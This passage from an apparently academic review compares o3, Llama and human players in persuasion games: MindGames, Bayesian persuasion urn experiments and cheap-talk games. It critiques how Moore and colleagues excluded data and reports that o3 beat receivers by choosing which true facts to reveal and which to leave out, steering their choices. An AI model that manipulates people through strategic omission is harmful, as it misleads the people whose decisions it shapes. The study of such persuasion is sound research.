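The bot's rule for ties also matters. In the second experiment, people chose the same proposal as the bot would have in 61 percent of games, a different proposal that was equally good on the revealed facts in 20 percent, and one that was better on the full facts in 19 percent. Senders won about 44 percent of these games and would have won about 4 percent against the bot, so nearly all of the disagreements must have been wins for the sender. About half of the extra wins were therefore ties in which the person went along with the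 sender and the bot would have kept its first choice.

Moore and colleagues conclude from the same figures that receivers' errors don't explain o3's success. That may be too generous to the receivers, because a choice can turn out well on the full facts even if nothing the receiver had heard supported it. Receivers also earned a dollar each time they picked the proposal that was best for them, and their average bonus was nine cents. They usually ended up at least as well off as with their first choice, but they rarely picked the best proposal.

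The comparison with human receivers also rests on a small part of the data. Moore and colleagues dropped games in which the receiver's first choice did not fit the assigned or estimated values, which removed half of the completed games in the second experiment and 61 percent in the third. o3's 94 percent comes from 18 games. When they relaxed the exclusions in the third experiment, o3 still outperformed people in games where the information was shown, but the finding that it gained more than people from seeing the information no longer held.

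### What the bot never asks itself

Moore and colleagues (2025) explain that the receiver in MindGames is a bot that takes everything at face value and does not consider what the sender may be leaving out. The game also prevents the sender from reporting anything false. It therefore tests whether a sender can select the right true facts for such a receiver, rather than equilibrium play, in which the receiver knows the sender's aims and interprets omissions accordingly.

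A sceptical receiver would be much harder to beat. If a sender praises A, criticises C and never mentions B, the receiver should wonder why B was left out. A receiver who knew how the games were constructed could choose correctly without any facts, because its best proposal is always the one that it didn't initially prefer and that the sender isn't promoting. The selection of facts that wins MindGames would fail against this receiver every time.

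The human receivers could have reasoned this way, but their small bonuses suggest that they seldom did. This fits what Jin and colleagues found about silence. It also means that o3 succeeded against human receivers who, like the bot, mostly overlooked what was missing.

### Putting models and people on one scale

MindGames has a known winning move, which other contests between models and people lack. Moore and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which persuaders with a financial incentive tried to influence people's quiz answers, and a language model was more persuasive than the human persuaders. Such a contest can show which side changed more answers, but nobody has calculated how many a perfect persuader would have changed.

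The ideal comparison would give models and people the same Bayesian persuasion game, with the same payoffs and receivers. The experiments with the urn and the letter come close, since they share a prior, a threshold and an optimal false-report rate. Judged by closeness to that rate, o3 appears to have been a better information designer than the students. Its payoff in Lin and colleagues' mathematical game implied a rate very close to the optimum, while fewer than half of the students' strategies were close to optimal, even in the better of the two groups with ρ at 0.8.

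But o3 was solving the game for idealised players, whereas the students faced other students, against whom a rate of about 0.37 earned the most. A sender using o3's rate with those receivers would have been too dishonest to earn as much. Li and colleagues' letters are even harder to compare with the students' schemes, because a solver chose the strategy and Llama only carried it out.

In cheap-talk games, the comparison is mostly about whether senders reveal too much or too little. Hasani Balyani and colleagues attributed their models' over-revealing to instruction training. Farina and colleagues note that people usually reveal too much in cheap-talk experiments as well, which Cai and Wang (2006) attributed to an aversion to lying. Instruction training may still be the cause in models, but over-revealing alone is not evidence for it, since people without such training also reveal too much.

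The repeated selling game of Shapira and colleagues is the closest match in payoffs, but it has no commitment. People outearned every model in that game.

An experimenter could run the urn experiment on a language model almost unchanged. Running all six versions would show whether the model's announced scheme changes with ρ and with the rules. A model that ignored commitment would announce "red" for every ball when messages are unrestricted and reveal every red ball when messages can be checked, as about a third of the students' strategies did. To compare the model with the students on the same scale, the experimenter would score the model's schemes against the students' recorded responses as well as the calculated responses of a Bayesian receiver.
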